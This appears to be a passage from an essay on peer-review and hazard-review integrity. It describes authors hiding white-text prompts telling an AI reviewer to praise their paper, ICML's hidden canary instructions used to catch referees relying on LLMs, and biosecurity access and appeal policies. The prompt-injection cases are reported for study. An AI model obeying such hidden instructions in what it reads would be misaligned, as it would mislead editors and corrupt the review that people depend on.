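In 2026 there were two well-documented uses of hidden text in papers, one by authors and one by conference organisers. Both involved ordinary peer review, in which referees judge whether research is sound, rather than hazard review. They are still useful evidence about how people behave when they think nobody is checking, and about how checking affects trust.

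Five academics at Northeast Forestry University in China hid instructions in a paper for a biomechanics journal. They used tiny white text, which a person would not see but an AI system might read, to tell the system to write a positive review and mention nothing negative. According to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by journal after investigation*, readers spotted the text after publication, and the authors admitted adding it to the revised manuscript. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, retracted the paper in November.

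This concealment shows why reviewers should compare versions. An editor who ran a program to list every difference between the first and second manuscripts would have seen the new text, whatever its colour. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that Nick Brown, who investigates problems in published research, found a similar instruction hidden in a preprint's figure just by searching for the word "Ignore". The journal version did not contain the instruction, so someone who checked only that version would have missed it.

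The organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used the same technique to catch referees who broke its rules on AI use. In 2026, some referees could use AI for limited help, while others agreed not to use it at all. Nobody who strongly preferred the permissive rule had to work under the strict one. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the organisers hid an instruction in each paper telling any AI system to include two particular phrases in its review. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was below one in ten billion. A person checked every flagged review.

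The organisers flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 referees who had broken a promise not to use AI. They removed those reviews and rejected 497 papers because their authors had supplied one of these referees. They estimated the chance of wrongly flagging even one review under the strict rule at 0.0001.

The method was easy to evade and was public knowledge for almost the whole review period, so it mainly caught referees who gave the file to an AI system and pasted in the answer. The 1% is therefore a minimum, and it doesn't measure how many referees used AI more carefully. Hazard reviewers could expect a similar pattern from a simple comparison of approved and published papers. It would catch careless authors and some who assumed that nobody would look, but few who had planned their deception well.

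Many researchers disliked the trap when NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, also used one in 2026. In a report by The Transmitter (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer argues that a trap "that presumes bad faith corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on". He also had a practical complaint, because he had initially rejected a paper after finding hidden text in it and assuming that its authors had put it there. He withdrew the objection only after finding the same kind of text in a second paper. When referees asked, the organisers told them not to penalise the authors, but a referee who didn't ask might have penalised them.

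Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, replied that researchers there had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of careless AI-written reviews. He is not a neutral judge of his own scheme, but his case is reasonable. ICML's referees had chosen or accepted a clear rule, and the organisers punished violations without claiming to know anyone's motives. The penalty was less fair to coauthors who had broken no promise but still lost their paper.

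A hazard reviewer can avoid most of Auer's objection by announcing the audit and choosing papers at random. Authors then know that someone may compare their published work with what they submitted, and being selected doesn't imply suspicion. Planting false information in a paper would be much harder to justify, because it could mislead someone who had done nothing wrong.

### Controlled access to sensitive detail

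Authors have less reason to seek another outlet if they can publish their main findings and still share the details with people who need them. NSABB wanted this arrangement for the H5N1 papers in 2012, but nobody had a workable system for sharing the details.

Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how the company handled a manuscript with potentially dangerous information. Microsoft sorted the data and code into tiers by hazard and arranged for IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit, to control access. Researchers who want the material must give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to grant access. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for software, with risk levels, criteria for who counts as a legitimate user, and ways to verify users.

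Like any hazard reviewer, the committee can be misled by an applicant who describes a harmful purpose in harmless terms. Checking someone's identity and employer helps, but it favours researchers at famous institutions over equally honest ones elsewhere. Approved users can also pass the material on, and the committee needs funding for as long as the details remain dangerous, which may be decades. These drawbacks are worth accepting for a few files that would save an attacker months of work, but not for information that a competent reader could reconstruct in an afternoon.

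### A fast appeal

Authors who lose an argument with a reviewer need a better option than publishing elsewhere. An appeal can be that option if it is heard by people other than the first reviewer, who see that reviewer's reasons and must answer by a fixed date. They can then weigh the original objection, which a second journal may not know about. Appeals mainly address open refusal and reviewer shopping.

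The NSA's voluntary scheme offered such a panel, and the agency chose only a minority of its members. The 2026 US policy is less helpful. It gives scientists no way to appeal. The independent body should complete its review within 90 days if practicable, with a 30-day route for emergencies and national security. Even 90 days would be long for a researcher in Fouchier's position, with a rival about to publish.

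In *Fairness and common sense can ease tensions*, Gerald Koocher describes a study in which he wanted to ask seriously ill adolescents whether they ever worried about dying. A doctor on the ethics board objected, and other members began to have doubts. The researchers pointed out that hundreds of young people had already answered the question without reported ill effects, and the board let the study proceed. Koocher also thinks boards should vote rather than seek consensus, because requiring consensus can let one outspoken member block a study.

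The evidence won't always be so clear. Appeals also expose the dangerous details to more people, and a panel that hears only from disappointed authors may gradually become more inclined to approve papers. To counter this, the panel should also review some papers that the first reviewer passed. Appeals won't prevent every author from acting dishonestly. One of the investigators Koocher heard about lost two appeals and then submitted invented data.

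### The burden on honest authors

The main objection to all this is that honest authors will do the paperwork while dishonest ones find another way to evade review. Wider review might even increase evasion if Keith-Spiegel and Koocher are right that harsh boards provoke deceit, though their evidence is weak. One critic of the US policy, quoted by Infection Control Today (2026), asks "what specific gap" another oversight committee would fill. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter rules fear that the policy's vague wording will make it less clear what the government will fund.

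Vague rules are especially hard on conscientious scientists, who stop and ask when they can't tell whether a rule applies, while less careful ones decide that it doesn't. The objection is therefore a strong argument against adding general reviews of everything. It is weaker against a remedy that fills a known gap with little extra work, such as a question about earlier refusals or an audit that doesn't affect most authors. Having no checks also hurts honest authors, because they face stricter demands after someone else's deceit comes to light.

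The reply depends on reviewers keeping the burden small. They could exempt routine work and reserve the cumulative file and the second reader for the few projects where a mistake would be serious. They should also drop checks that find nothing useful, although a clean result from a small audit doesn't prove a check is useless. Mackelprang and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot and using its results to improve the system. A pilot could record how long each check delayed authors, how many undisclosed changes it found, and how many authors withdrew their papers and published them elsewhere. The last figure would be the hardest to collect, but without it a journal could believe it had made dangerous papers safer when it had only driven them away.
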